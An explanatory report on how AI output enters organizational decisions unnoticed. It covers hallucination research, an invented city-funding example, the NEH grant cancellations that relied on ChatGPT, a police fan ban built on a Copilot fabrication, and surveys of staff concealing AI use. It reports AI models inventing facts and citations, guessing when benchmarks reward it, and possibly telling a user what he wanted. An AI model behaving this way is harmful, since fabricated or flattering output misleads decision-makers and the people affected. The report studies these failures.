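# Detecting Hidden Dependence on AI Outputs in Organizational Decisions

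## What is hidden dependence on AI output?

An organization has a hidden dependence on AI output when one of its decisions would have been different without something an AI model produced, and someone who needs to know this doesn't. The output can be text, a score, a classification, a summary or code. The decisions of interest are those that materially affect someone's money, rights, health, safety or opportunities, or that commit the organization to a policy. Examples include decisions about grants, benefit claims, care plans and police deployments.

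Organizations faced similar problems long before chatbots. Staff have often brought in software and devices without the IT department's approval, a habit known as shadow IT. Banks developed model risk management, in which they list, test and monitor models whose errors could cause losses or bad decisions. Generative AI adds a further difficulty because its output is often ordinary prose, which people can copy, shorten and sign as their own.

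### Why a language model can be fluent and wrong

Much of this prose comes from large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model writes an answer by repeatedly predicting which words are likely to come next. Developers build these models in two stages, outlined in *A practical risk framework for large language model use*. In pre-training, the model learns to predict words from a very large body of text. Fine-tuning then trains it to follow instructions and be helpful. Neither stage requires the model to look up facts, although many products now add a search tool.

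A language model learns grammar and spelling almost perfectly because their patterns recur throughout its training text, but no pattern lets it work out a stranger's birthday. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) derives a lower bound on how often a model gets such facts wrong. In a simplified setting, the error rate of a model fresh from pre-training is at least about the fraction of these facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear only once, at least about a fifth of the birthdays the model gives should be invented. The sentences containing them will still be well written, so a reader who relies on clumsy writing to spot careless work gets no sign that the dates are wrong.

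Later training removes many of these errors, but the usual tests of models reward guessing. Most give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses when unsure outscores one that answers "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues cite a test of short factual questions on which OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini. o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that a model can avoid inventing an answer by declining to give one.

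Researchers call these confident inventions hallucinations. One common kind is the fabricated reference, a citation to a work or event that does not exist. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. The chatbots gave three different titles and years, all wrong.

How often models fabricate answers varies enormously. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 made-up species names and explicitly allowed "NA" as an answer. The best model invented a classification 0.5% of the time and the worst 92%. The wording of the request matters too. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, compared raw pre-trained models with fine-tuned versions, all of them open-weight and well below the strongest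 models now in use. Asking for citations raised the fabrication rate by 48 percentage points more in the fine-tuned versions than in the raw ones. A manager who does not know that a model wrote a paragraph also does not know which model it was or how the request was worded, and without those details cannot sensibly estimate how likely the paragraph is to be wrong.

A summary can also mislead without containing an invented fact. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarize news interviews and product reviews, then classified each source and summary as positive, negative or neutral. The summary's classification differed from the source's in about 22% of cases. The models (GPT-3.5, two versions of Llama 3, and Phi-3) were small or old even then, so this figure is a poor guide to current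 ones. The study also assumed, but did not test, that a shift in tone would change what a reader decides.

### From source to signature: an invented example

In most organizations, the person who signs off on a decision has not read the source material. Someone summarizes it, someone else turns the summary into a memo, and another person reduces the memo to a recommendation for that person to sign. Each step leaves out information by design.

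Suppose a city pays for home visits to older residents who live alone, and a committee must decide whether to renew the funding. Its evidence is a 70-page evaluation, which reports that emergency hospital admissions fell among the people visited, that the group was too small to rule out chance, and that a second year of data should settle the matter. An analyst with a deadline uploads the evaluation to a chatbot through a private account and asks for a one-page summary with supporting sources. The chatbot's summary includes the sentence "There is no evidence that the visits reduce emergency admissions" and cites a review of similar schemes that does not exist.

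The analyst pastes the page into a four-page memo and rewrites the opening. The manager cuts the memo to half a page, drops the citation to save space and keeps the sentence about admissions. The committee has eleven other items that evening. One member reads the sentence aloud, and the committee votes five to four against renewal.

| Step | What the person knows | Traces that survive |
|---|---|---|
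| The analyst requests a summary | A chatbot wrote it; nobody has compared it with the evaluation | Chat history in a private account; a network record, if the analyst used the office connection |
| The analyst writes the memo | Which paragraphs came from the chatbot | The chatbot's wording; the nonexistent review; perhaps a large paste in the version history |
| The manager shortens it | The memo came from the analyst, who presumably read the evaluation | One sentence; the longer draft, if the system keeps old versions |
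| The committee votes | Officials have assessed the evidence | The same sentence in the agenda papers, perhaps also in the minutes |
| A resident receives the letter | The visits will stop for lack of evidence | A paraphrase of the sentence |

The reference to the nonexistent review was the easiest thing for an outsider to catch, since anyone could have looked the review up. Routine editing removed the reference but left the sentence that decided the vote. The remaining evidence of the chatbot's part is scattered between a private account, an old draft and possibly a server log. Only some of it belongs to the decision file, meaning the documents, data and messages from which someone could later reconstruct the decision.

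### Dependence as a question about what would have happened

*Use* of AI means that someone produced or read an AI output on the way to a decision. *Dependence* means that the decision would also have been different, or nobody could have made it, if the output had been different or absent. A reviewer can test for dependence by changing or removing the output, keeping the rest of the case fixed, and checking whether the decision changes. Let $D(c, a)$ be the decision that follows from an AI output $a$ when everything else about the case is $c$. The decision depends on the output if $D(c, a') \neq D(c, a)$, where $a'$ is whatever replaces the output, including nothing.

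Philosophers and courts use the same idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) sets out David Lewis's version, in which one actual event causally depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. Lawyers call this but-for causation. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), an employment discrimination case, the U.S. Supreme Court described the test this way: "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes." The court added that events often have several but-for causes. For example, a collision may happen both because one driver ran a red light and because another failed to signal. Likewise, the city's vote may have depended on both the chatbot's sentence and the manager's cut. A decision can depend on AI output even if that output is not the only cause, or even the main one.

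To hold the case fixed, we follow Lewis's rule and leave the past as it was up to the moment of the change. If we imagine the analyst without the chatbot's summary, the deadline still stands, so we can't assume the analyst had an extra week to read the evaluation. The rule also helps us avoid mistaking agreement for influence. If the evaluation had been damning, the chatbot would have written a negative summary and a committee that read the original would have voted no, but the evaluation would have caused both the summary and the vote.

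Whether the AI changed the decision also depends on the choice of $a'$, the alternative with which its actual output is compared. With no summary at all, the memo might have left out admissions, or the committee might have postponed the item. With an accurate summary ("admissions fell, but the group was too small to be sure"), one member might have switched sides. Comparing with the accurate summary isolates the damage done by the error, while comparing with no summary shows whether the organization could have decided without AI.

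Backups complicate matters further. Suppose the manager always asks the same chatbot for any finding that a memo lacks. Without the analyst's summary, the manager would have obtained nearly the same sentence and the vote would not have changed, even though the sentence the committee heard came from that summary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this structure, called preemption, with two assassins, one of whom holds fire only because the other shoots. Lewis's remedy was to trace a chain of events in which each link depends on the one before. Following a sentence from draft to draft is similar, and it can show how the sentence reached the committee without showing that the vote depended on it. Replacing the summary with an accurate one works better here than deleting it, because the manager would then have had a finding and no reason to consult the chatbot. The definition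 therefore covers an output that is different as well as one that is absent.

Chance also affects human decisions, and a five-to-four vote might have gone the other way on another evening. Lewis later restated dependence in terms of probability, so that an effect depends on a cause if it would have been much less likely without it. For a single decision, we can often show only that it would have been much less likely without the AI output.

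A decision can involve AI output without depending on it. The analyst might have used the chatbot only to correct spelling, or every committee member might have read the evaluation and ignored the memo. Dependence without visible use is harder to notice. An AI filter that ranks 400 grant applications and passes on the top 40 may leave no text in any of those 40 files, yet it most affects the applicants whose files nobody opens. A committee member might also search the web the night before the decision and read the AI summary above the results. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) found that readers considered summaries stressing harms more useful than those stressing benefits, but trusted both about equally. The committee member has little reason to mention the summary to anyone.

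### Hidden from whom, and checked by whom

Dependence on AI output can be hidden from some people and known to others. In the city's case, the analyst knows about the chatbot's part, but the signatory, here the committee, may not. Careful reading may not reveal it, since people comparing research abstracts in *LLM or Human?* (2026) could not reliably distinguish human-written, AI-edited and AI-generated ones without labels. The chatbot's part may also be hidden from the control functions (the auditors, lawyers, security staff and records managers whose job is to catch such dependence) and from the person affected, who cannot challenge a summary without knowing that it existed.

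Dependence on AI output can be known to some people and hidden from others. A security team may have a log of an analyst's chatbot visits that no committee member sees. A committee may knowingly use a scoring tool that its auditors have approved, while the letter to the applicant does not mention it.

An output is *unvetted* if nobody competent has checked it for accuracy and for fitness for this particular decision. A summary good enough for a press briefing, for example, may be too coarse to settle a budget. Whether an output is vetted is separate from whether it is hidden. The analyst could have vetted the summary by comparing every sentence with the evaluation, and still hidden it by telling no one about the chatbot. A memo openly headed "summary by AI" could go through unvetted because nobody read it.

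### Three routes into the file

The analyst chose the tool independently, which is the most familiar route to hidden dependence. This is *shadow AI*, which Silic and colleagues, quoted in *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), define as "the unsanctioned use of AI systems outside approved governance frameworks". It also includes tools that staff build. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues interviewed leaders at 27 Australian operators of energy, water and communications services. One leader described colleagues setting up their own document-searching chatbots, which management discovered only when the builders wanted to share them.

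AI output can enter decisions through a tool that was approved only for other uses. The city might license an assistant for drafting emails, and the analyst might use it to summarize evaluations, which a list of permitted software would not reveal. A participant in the Australian interviews described staff using "approved technology with data they have approved access to" in ways that nobody had assessed.

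AI can also come inside something the organization bought or received, such as a software package, a consultant's report, or an application form. The Australian interviewees complained of suppliers who switched on AI features in existing products and mentioned them only in small print. In the city's case, the consultancy that wrote the evaluation might have used a chatbot for its executive summary. The analyst could then read every page, write the memo by hand, answer honestly that no AI was involved, and still pass the chatbot's sentence to the committee.

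Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues instead sort cases by the security control that fails, so they group new vendor features with unapproved uses of approved tools and treat locally built systems as a separate category. For finding AI output, it is more useful to sort cases by where to look: what staff do on their devices, what they do with approved tools, or what comes in from outside.

### Finding a tool, a text or an influence

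Different detection methods establish different things, and people easily mistake one finding for another. Device and network monitoring detects tools. *Detecting Shadow AI*, for instance, presents a detector for unapproved AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps) on company computers. A similar record might show that the city's analyst opened a chatbot on Tuesday afternoon, but not whether the analyst used it for the home visits or for something unrelated. It would also miss the consultancy's chatbot.

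Examining the memo means looking for text that a model wrote. That could work on the four-page draft, with its long unedited passages and nonexistent review. The committee's half page offers only one sentence as evidence, and if the manager had reworded it, the chatbot's claim would still be there but none of its wording would. Such methods also flag passages in which AI had no part.

To find out whether a sentence influenced the committee, an investigator has to ask whether the vote would have changed if the committee had heard an accurate sentence instead. This test works the same way whether a chatbot or an analyst wrote the original, so a positive result shows that the sentence mattered but not who wrote it. To establish that the city's decision depended on AI, the investigator would also have to show that a model produced the sentence. In the example, the evidence that a model produced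 it is mostly in the analyst's private account, and the evidence that it affected the vote depends on what nine committee members were thinking.

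## How have hidden AI outputs come to light?

Most of what the public knows about hidden AI output in real decisions comes from a few cases. The two with the fullest evidence are a mass cancellation of humanities grants in the United States and a ban on visiting football fans in England. In both, a court or an inspectorate later collected emails, spreadsheets and testimony, so we can trace an AI output from the person who asked for it towards the decision.

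### The humanities grants

Between April 1 and 3, 2025, more than 1,400 grantees of the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) received notice that their funding had ended. The NEH is the US agency that funds research and public projects in fields such as history and philosophy, and the lost grants were worth over $100 million. Grantees and scholarly associations sued, and in May 2026 Judge McMahon, a federal judge in New York, ruled the cancellations unlawful. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* explains in detail how they happened.

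The review began without AI. After executive orders in January 2025 required agencies to end funding for "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) and some related subjects, NEH staff rated each grant made since January 2021 as low, medium, high or "not applicable". In March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a unit of the president's office set up to cut spending, took over the review. Neither had ever administered grants. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal" and "melting pot" and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

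Fox then went back to the grants that NEH staff had marked "not applicable", looking for more to cancel. He submitted their short descriptions to ChatGPT one by one, each with the same question: "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" ChatGPT had to begin with yes or no and give an explanation in under 120 characters. Fox's spreadsheet contains 1,162 descriptions. He gave ChatGPT no definition of DEI and admitted being unsure how it interpreted the term. ChatGPT never received the grant applications, and neither Fox nor Cavanaugh had read them.

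Some of ChatGPT's answers were strange. It classified a project to recover damaged ancient writings attributed to Moses as DEI because the project would give insight into Jewish thought. It answered "Yes" for a history of how the plastics industry lobbied cities over building codes, with an explanation that mentioned only plastics, officials and waste and ended with the hashtag "#DEI". It said a plan to digitize old medical books with movable paper flaps was "promoting inclusivity in digitization efforts".

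McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had guessed what Fox wanted and supplied reasons to please him. That is possible, but nobody tested it, and the standard question did not mention cancelling anything. The question's wording alone may explain much of the result. Almost every humanities project relates "at all" to some group of people, so a model given no definition could answer yes to nearly any of them. The plastics answer is harder to explain by the wording.

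Fox merged ChatGPT's answers with NEH staff's ratings. The final lists marked each grant "Yes" or "No" and gave a short "DEI Rationale". Fox and Cavanaugh presented the lists to Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman. Nobody told McDonald where the rationales came from. He later testified that he hadn't known ChatGPT was used and did not think AI was a suitable tool for choosing grants to cancel.

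McDonald noticed that some of the rationales were bad. On April 1 he wrote to Fox that there was no justification for cancelling a project when the rationale itself made clear that it had no DEI component. In the same email he conceded that the decision was Fox's, and Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice. When shown the rationale for the flap books under oath, McDonald said that it "mischaracterizes the grant". He was a competent reader who caught errors in the AI output without knowing that it was AI output, but he lacked the power to act on them.

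Who did not know is a more complicated question here than in the invented city. The termination letters carried McDonald's name, but DOGE staff had written them, typed his signature and sent them from an address outside the NEH's email system. McMahon concluded that DOGE had made the decisions. Fox, who helped make them, was fully aware of ChatGPT's role. McDonald, the grantees and, for months, the court did not know about it.

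The grantees had no way of guessing that ChatGPT was involved. Their letters cited the agency's changed needs and priorities but left out the rationales, so the historian of plastics never saw the sentence ending in "#DEI". The first lawsuits, in May 2025, challenged the cancellations on other grounds. McMahon temporarily blocked the cancellations that year on a record that did not mention ChatGPT.

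The government had given the court 27 documents as the complete record of its decision. On December 18, 2025, McMahon ruled that nothing in them explained how the grants were selected, and ordered the government to supply what was missing. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, more than eight months after the letters went out. These revealed the keyword searches and the use of ChatGPT for the first time. If McMahon had accepted the 27 documents as complete, ChatGPT's role might never have emerged.

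The evidence that DOGE used ChatGPT on a large scale is overwhelming, but it is less certain whether any particular grant would have survived a different answer, so dependence would have to be argued grant by grant. When NEH staff had marked a grant "not applicable", a "Yes" from ChatGPT supplied a reason for cancellation that the staff had not found. But DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its cancellation lists and spared only about 40 of the grants awarded under President Biden. McDonald testified that the aim was "a clean slate", and his colleague Adam Wolfson recalled Fox and Cavanaugh making clear that they also wanted to cancel grants that merely didn't fit the new administration's priorities. Many grants would therefore probably have been cancelled whatever ChatGPT had answered. McMahon counted ChatGPT's rationales as one of several means of selection, alongside keyword searches and the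 mere fact that a grant was awarded under Biden.

### The football match that never took place

On November 6, 2025, Aston Villa played Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham with no visiting fans in the stadium. Three weeks earlier, the city's Safety Advisory Group, a panel the council convenes to advise on safety at sports grounds, had decided that Maccabi's supporters should get no tickets. The local force, West Midlands Police, had recommended this. In a later written report to the group, the force stated that Maccabi's most recent match in the United Kingdom had been against West Ham on November 9, 2023, but the two clubs did not play each other that day.

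Someone leaked the report to the press, and members of Parliament began to ask where the match had come from. On December 1 the force's chief constable, Craig Guildford, told the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee that the error came from "social media scraping", according to the transcript published by UK Parliament. When committee member Paul Kohler suggested that the force had done an AI search and put the result straight into the report, Guildford replied, "No, not at all."

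Five weeks later the Home Affairs Committee called Guildford back. Its *Oral evidence* (2026) records him saying this time, "We do not use AI." He said an officer had found nothing in the national football policing system and had googled the answer. The chair asked whether that meant Google's AI function, and Guildford said he had been told it was just a Google search. Mike O'Hara, the assistant chief constable, also told the committee that the force had not used AI.

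Meanwhile the police inspectorate gathered about 200 documents and interviewed 20 people for its own review. Guildford told the inspectors, too, that his force had not used AI to prepare the report. Another interviewee from the force contradicted him, saying clearly that the match was "an AI hallucination" from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. Cooke (2026) reported this to the home secretary on January 14 in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*.

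Guildford wrote that he had learned of the Copilot search on January 9, three days after his second denial. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) accepts that he did not mislead its members on purpose. The committee had seen evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorized, and it understood that someone had disclosed it inside the force by January 6 but that the news had not reached the chief constable. It still criticized his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity", because he had known since December 1 that members suspected AI. In a similar case, a denial from the head of an organization is weak evidence. Guildford was passing on what others had told him, and the person who had run the search was several ranks below him.

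### What the police knew, and when

The invented match could have influenced decisions made long before the written report. In a letter to the committee, Guildford (2026) traced it back to early September. Within two weeks, the Copilot result had reached both the "gold" commander, who sets the strategy for a large event in British policing, and the "silver" commander, who turns that strategy into a tactical plan.

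| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 5 | The force's intelligence manager uses Copilot to research when Maccabi last played in the UK, and emails the result to the silver commander, who notes it in the tactical plan |
| September 17 | The intelligence manager briefs the result to the first gold meeting |
| October 1 | A chief inspector talks to Dutch police about the disorder around Maccabi's match in Amsterdam in November 2024 |
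| October 7 | The force briefs the Safety Advisory Group orally |
| October 10 | The gold commander writes to the group's chair about Amsterdam; some of the material comes from an AI search |
| October 16 | The group decides that Maccabi fans should get no tickets |
| October 24 | The group considers the matter afresh, with a written report, dated the day before, that includes the West Ham match |

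Guildford's letter shows that the commanders who recommended the ban had had the invented match in their plans for almost six weeks. Without the letter, a reader of the written report might conclude that the match came too late to affect the group's decision, which had been made a week earlier.

But an output can sit in a file for six weeks without changing anything. O'Hara told the committee that when the gold meeting first heard of the match, the force was still planning to receive Maccabi's fans. It kept planning for them until after the conversation with the Dutch police. The sentence about West Ham, as Cooke quotes it, also does not mention violence. Guildford's claim that it made no material difference is therefore plausible for that one sentence.

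The Amsterdam material is more serious. The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some of the force's key claims about the disorder there also began with a query to Copilot. The gold commander's letter of October 10 already contained AI-derived material. The commander wrote that the Dutch had deployed 2,000 officers, that people "were thrown into the river", and that the disorder was organized and aimed at Muslim communities. Dutch police told the inspectorate that they had deployed 1,200 officers and that the person thrown into a canal was a Maccabi supporter. The letter went to the chair six days before the group's decision, and it concerned the subject that a review by the UK's football policing unit had identified as the "tipping point" for the ban.

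This AI output came early enough to influence the decision and was relevant to it, but it is hard to say how much the decision depended on it. The committee did not publish a list of the claims that came from Copilot, and the force attributed several of the disputed claims to the call with the Dutch police. The chief inspector's handwritten notes of that call might have settled some of this, but he typed them up as an email on October 9 and threw them away. Unless the confidential material is more precise, nobody can now be sure which false claims came from Copilot and which from a misunderstanding on the call.

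Cooke reviewed recordings of the meetings and found that the October 16 briefing did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies. He nonetheless thought that they "would of course have been" in the commanders' minds when they chose to recommend a ban. This is a reasonable inference, since the commanders had written or read the claims, but it is not certain. The force also had grounds unrelated to Amsterdam, including high-confidence intelligence that some local people were calling on others to arm themselves before the match. With accurate information about Amsterdam, the commanders might have recommended fewer tickets, supervised coaches, or the same ban.

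The written report may have mattered more on October 24, when the chair wanted the group to consider the question afresh. By then the force had added more false claims to those in the letter. Cooke found that some of the material had bypassed the force's intelligence staff, whose commander took no part in preparing the report. Those staff were supposed to catch errors like the nonexistent match, but they never had the chance to check the document.

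The Independent Office for Police Conduct, which investigates serious complaints against the police, began a conduct investigation on January 19, 2026, and it is still open. The force itself had referred a senior officer and a staff member over the use of AI (IOPC, 2026). In an update on August 26, IOPC (2026) named Guildford, who had since retired, as under investigation along with three officers and a staff member. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. By then, investigators had examined more than 600 pieces of evidence but had not decided whether anyone had a case to answer. Their update describes the October 24 briefing as having "underpinned" the ban, but given the dates, that can be true only of the group's second look at the question.

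### A consultancy, a health policy and a city's chats

AI output can also come from a supplier. In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report that it had bought from the consultancy Deloitte for about 440,000 Australian dollars. Deloitte had reviewed the department's system for automatically penalizing people on welfare who miss appointments or other obligations. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited a colleague of his at the university with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field, and the book turned out not to exist. In October the Associated Press reported that Rudge had found up to 20 errors and alerted the press.

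Deloitte then produced a corrected version and agreed to repay part of its fee. It removed the nonexistent works and an invented quotation from a court judgment, and disclosed for the first time that the consultants had used a language model. The department maintained that the substance and recommendations had not changed. Rudge doubted that anyone could trust recommendations built on such a method. Correcting the footnotes does not settle who is right, because the dispute is about how far the recommendations depended on the model. To settle it, someone would have to redo the analysis without the model.

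Rudge could catch the error because the department had published the report with its references and he happened to know the supposed author. An official who received the same text as an internal briefing, without the footnotes, would have had much less evidence of the error.

A US court opinion of August 2026 on the health department's teen pregnancy policy also involved faulty references. Some of the seven cited articles did not exist or were misattributed. A nonexistent article is stronger evidence of AI use than a wrong attribution, because people have always misattributed articles but are much less likely to cite a nonexistent one through carelessness alone. Even so, such a reference doesn't show which tool produced it or whether the officials who set the policy relied on it.

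In November 2026, the news site Transformer reported on 1,974 ChatGPT sessions obtained through a records request in Kingsland, a small city in Georgia. Such a request needs neither a lawsuit nor a suspicious footnote, and it can produce the question someone typed and the answer that came back, which were missing in the invented city. However, it can only reach chats that a public body still holds. A session also shows only that someone used ChatGPT, so a reader would still have to connect it to a particular decision.

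### Who found out, and which cases stay hidden

In the grants, police and Deloitte cases, at least one person involved in the work knew about the AI from the start, and outsiders made it public after the decision or the publication. The Deloitte errors surfaced within weeks. Cooke's letter came four months after the Copilot search, and ChatGPT's part in the grants took longer still to emerge. None of the public accounts attributes the discovery to a list of approved software, a network log or a routine audit.

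A visible error could make outsiders suspect AI use, but confirming it sometimes took the power to compel answers. The West Ham match made an MP suspect AI, but the committee received only two denials, and it took an inspectorate's interviews to identify the tool. Rudge had no such powers, but Deloitte had a paying client and a public embarrassment to deal with, and it disclosed the model itself. In the grants case, outsiders could see no error because the rationales stayed in a spreadsheet. The plaintiffs obtained them only because they had lost money, had lawyers, and were before a judge who would not accept an incomplete file.

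These routes to discovery also determine which cases we know about. If Copilot had named one of Maccabi's real matches in England, against Chelsea or Stoke, Kohler would have had no invented match to ask about. The intelligence manager would still have used AI in the same way, and the claims about Amsterdam could have been just as wrong. Routine editing can also hide a case by removing the visible error, as it did when the manager in the invented city cut the false citation.

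Controversial decisions are also more likely to be exposed. The grants and the fan ban were national news, and people had the motive and means to investigate them. A family that loses a care service after a poor summary may accept the letter and never ask for the file. Public bodies probably also dominate the known cases because courts, parliamentary committees and records laws can force them to open their files, while a private employer or insurer may face nothing similar unless someone sues. An organization that catches and fixes an AI error before making a decision has little reason to announce it, so the known cases may make internal checks look worse than they are.

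Nobody can estimate from these cases how common hidden AI output is, or how often it is wrong, because they overrepresent spectacular errors and contested decisions and leave out nearly every case in which the output was correct. The cases do show that AI output can get past a signatory, a chief constable and a paying client. In the grants case, the first set of documents given to a court did not reveal it either.

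## How common is it, and will staff say so?

Surveys can capture the ordinary uses of AI that never lead to a lawsuit or a parliamentary hearing. The University of Melbourne survey *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) covered 48,340 people in 47 countries, who answered online between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. It received funding from the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. Of the 32,352 employees in the sample, 58% said they intentionally used AI at work at least every few months. Most of these users relied on free public tools rather than ones from their employer.

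Almost half of employees who used AI said they had broken their organization's policies in doing so. The share was highest, at 67%, among those whose organization had banned generative AI, though a ban also makes ordinary use a breach. Of all the employees who used AI, 57% said they had concealed their use, by presenting AI-generated content as their own or avoiding any mention of the tool, and 66% said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it.

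These shares include people who answered "rarely". Asked how often they relied on AI output without evaluating it, 24% said rarely and 42% said sometimes or more often. Someone who once trusted a chatbot's answer about a meeting room is therefore counted the same as someone who does so every week with benefit claims. The shares also cover only employees who use AI, so they would be lower for a whole workforce.

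Staff in government and in health and social care, who make many consequential decisions, were among the least likely to use AI at work (43–47%). But once the researchers accounted for how often people used AI, careless and inappropriate use was about as common in these sectors as in other industries. AI use has probably grown since the survey. In the 17 countries the team also surveyed in 2022, the share of employees using AI at work had already risen from 54% to 67%.

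The American results differ from the global ones, and the two are easy to confuse. The US column below comes from the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a short summary of the same survey.

| What employees said they had done | 47 countries | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI in ways that broke policies or guidelines | Almost half | 44% |
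| Relied on AI output without evaluating it | 66% | 58% |
| Made mistakes at work because of AI | 56% | 57% |
| Presented AI-generated content as their own | 57%, including people who only avoided mentioning AI | 50% |

KPMG's brochure for companies, *Shadow AI is already here* (2025), presents the American figures of 44%, 57% and 58% as results of a "global survey". A KPMG press release (2025) puts the share of Americans who presented AI content as their own at 53%, while the summary puts it at 50%.

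The brochure also offers KPMG's help with finding and monitoring AI tools. Companies that sell security software also benefit from alarming numbers, which is one reason to give their surveys less weight. A more important reason is that a vendor may publish a headline percentage without the sample, the response rate or the wording. Readers then can't tell whether "unapproved AI" includes a grammar checker, or whether the respondents were employees or IT managers guessing about employees. KPMG's funding does not by itself discredit the Melbourne study, because Gillespie and colleagues published their questions and answer options, which show that "rarely" counts.

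### Doctors and judges

*How are GPs using AI*, published by the Nuffield Trust in December 2025, reports a survey of 2,108 general practitioners (GPs), the UK's family doctors, in which 28% said they used AI in their clinical work. That 28% consists of 13% who used only tools provided by their practice, 11% who used only tools they had found themselves, and 4% who used both. Just over half of the GPs who used AI therefore used at least one tool that their practice had not provided. Such a tool isn't necessarily secret or forbidden, but the practice may have no record of it.

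Of the GPs who used AI, 28% used it to support clinical decisions, or about 8% of all respondents. About twice as many users, 57%, had it write notes and other clinical documents. The next doctor may then base a decision on those notes. Uppsala University's *One in Four UK GPs Now Using Generative AI in Clinical Practice* (2025) describes a separate survey with a similar overall result, in which 95% reported no professional training in AI and 85% said their employer had not encouraged its use.

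Judges gave less consistent answers. In December 2025, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026, *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*) emailed a random sample of 502 US federal judges, and 112 replied. They first asked how often the judges used each of twelve products in their work, from ChatGPT to the AI research tools in legal databases. While 38.4% reported never using any of them, 51% chose "I don't use AI in my work" when a later question listed tasks and offered that option. Fifteen judges chose it after reporting that they used at least one of the products, including three who reported weekly use.

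Those fifteen may have overlooked occasional use, or they may not think of a search in a legal database as AI. Either way, asking about named products revealed use that a general question had missed, among the same people in the same five-minute survey. An organization that asks its staff only "Do you use AI?" should expect a similar undercount.

The judges' answers about their staff are even less reliable. In all, 45% said nobody else in their chambers used AI, but a few wrote that they didn't know. Jaitley and colleagues think judges are more likely to miss their clerks' AI use than to imagine it. With 112 replies, the margin of error is also about nine percentage points, even if the judges who didn't reply resemble those who did.

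### Why people under-report

Staff who know they used AI may prefer not to say so. They may have broken a rule, fear looking lazy, or doubt that their employer's "anonymous" survey is anonymous. Psychologists call the tendency to give answers that make us look good *social desirability bias*.

In *Underreporting of AI Use*, Ling, Kale and Imas (2025) investigated whether this bias explains why estimates of AI use in the same setting can differ by up to 40 percentage points. They asked 338 university students about their own AI use and that of their peers. About 60% said they used AI themselves, but their answers about their peers implied a rate of about 90%. The peers come from the same student body, so the two figures should roughly match if everyone were well informed and honest.

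Concealment may not account for the whole 30-point gap. Students may also overestimate how many others use AI, perhaps because a classmate who talks about ChatGPT is more memorable than one who works without it. The University of Chicago's *Are students hiding their AI use* describes a follow-up survey in which undergraduates attributed the gap mainly to shame and a fear of seeming incompetent. Their answers fit the researchers' explanation but are limited evidence for it, because the students were interpreting someone else's result and most people can think of reasons why others might lie.

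The Melbourne survey has a similar-looking gap, with 47% of employees admitting they had used AI in ways that could be considered inappropriate and 63% saying they had seen or heard of others doing so. This gap is weak evidence about honesty, because many employees can notice the same colleague doing it.

### What it costs to admit using AI

Employees who expect admitting AI use to hurt them are often right. In *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) report four preregistered experiments with 4,439 participants, which found that people who use AI at work both expect and receive worse judgments of their competence and motivation.

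An earlier poster, Reif, Larrick and Soll's *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), describes three of the designs. In one, employees expected to seem lazier and less competent if they got help from AI than from another source. In another, evaluators did rate AI users that way, even compared with people who had no help. In the third, a hiring task with a real incentive to choose well, participants who did not use AI themselves hired AI users at a lower rate.

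The penalty also appears when the work is the same. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) had 1,026 engineers review identical code and varied only the description of how a colleague had written it. Reviewers who believed the colleague had used AI rated that person's competence 9% lower on average. The penalty was larger for women and older workers, who may therefore have more reason to hide their AI use. If so, a staff survey would undercount AI use most in these groups.

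Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, looked at trust instead of competence. They covered tasks ranging from data analysis to art, and people in roles such as supervisor and professor. Across 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, Schilke and Reimann found that disclosing AI use made others trust a person less. University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* gives some of the effect sizes:

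- Students' trust fell by 16% when they learned that a professor had used AI for grading.
- Investors' trust in a firm fell by 18% when its advertisements disclosed AI use.
- Clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20%.

Schilke and Reimann found that disclosing AI use reduced trust, whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. The loss was smaller, but still present, among evaluators who liked technology and thought AI was accurate. Trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use than when people disclosed it themselves.

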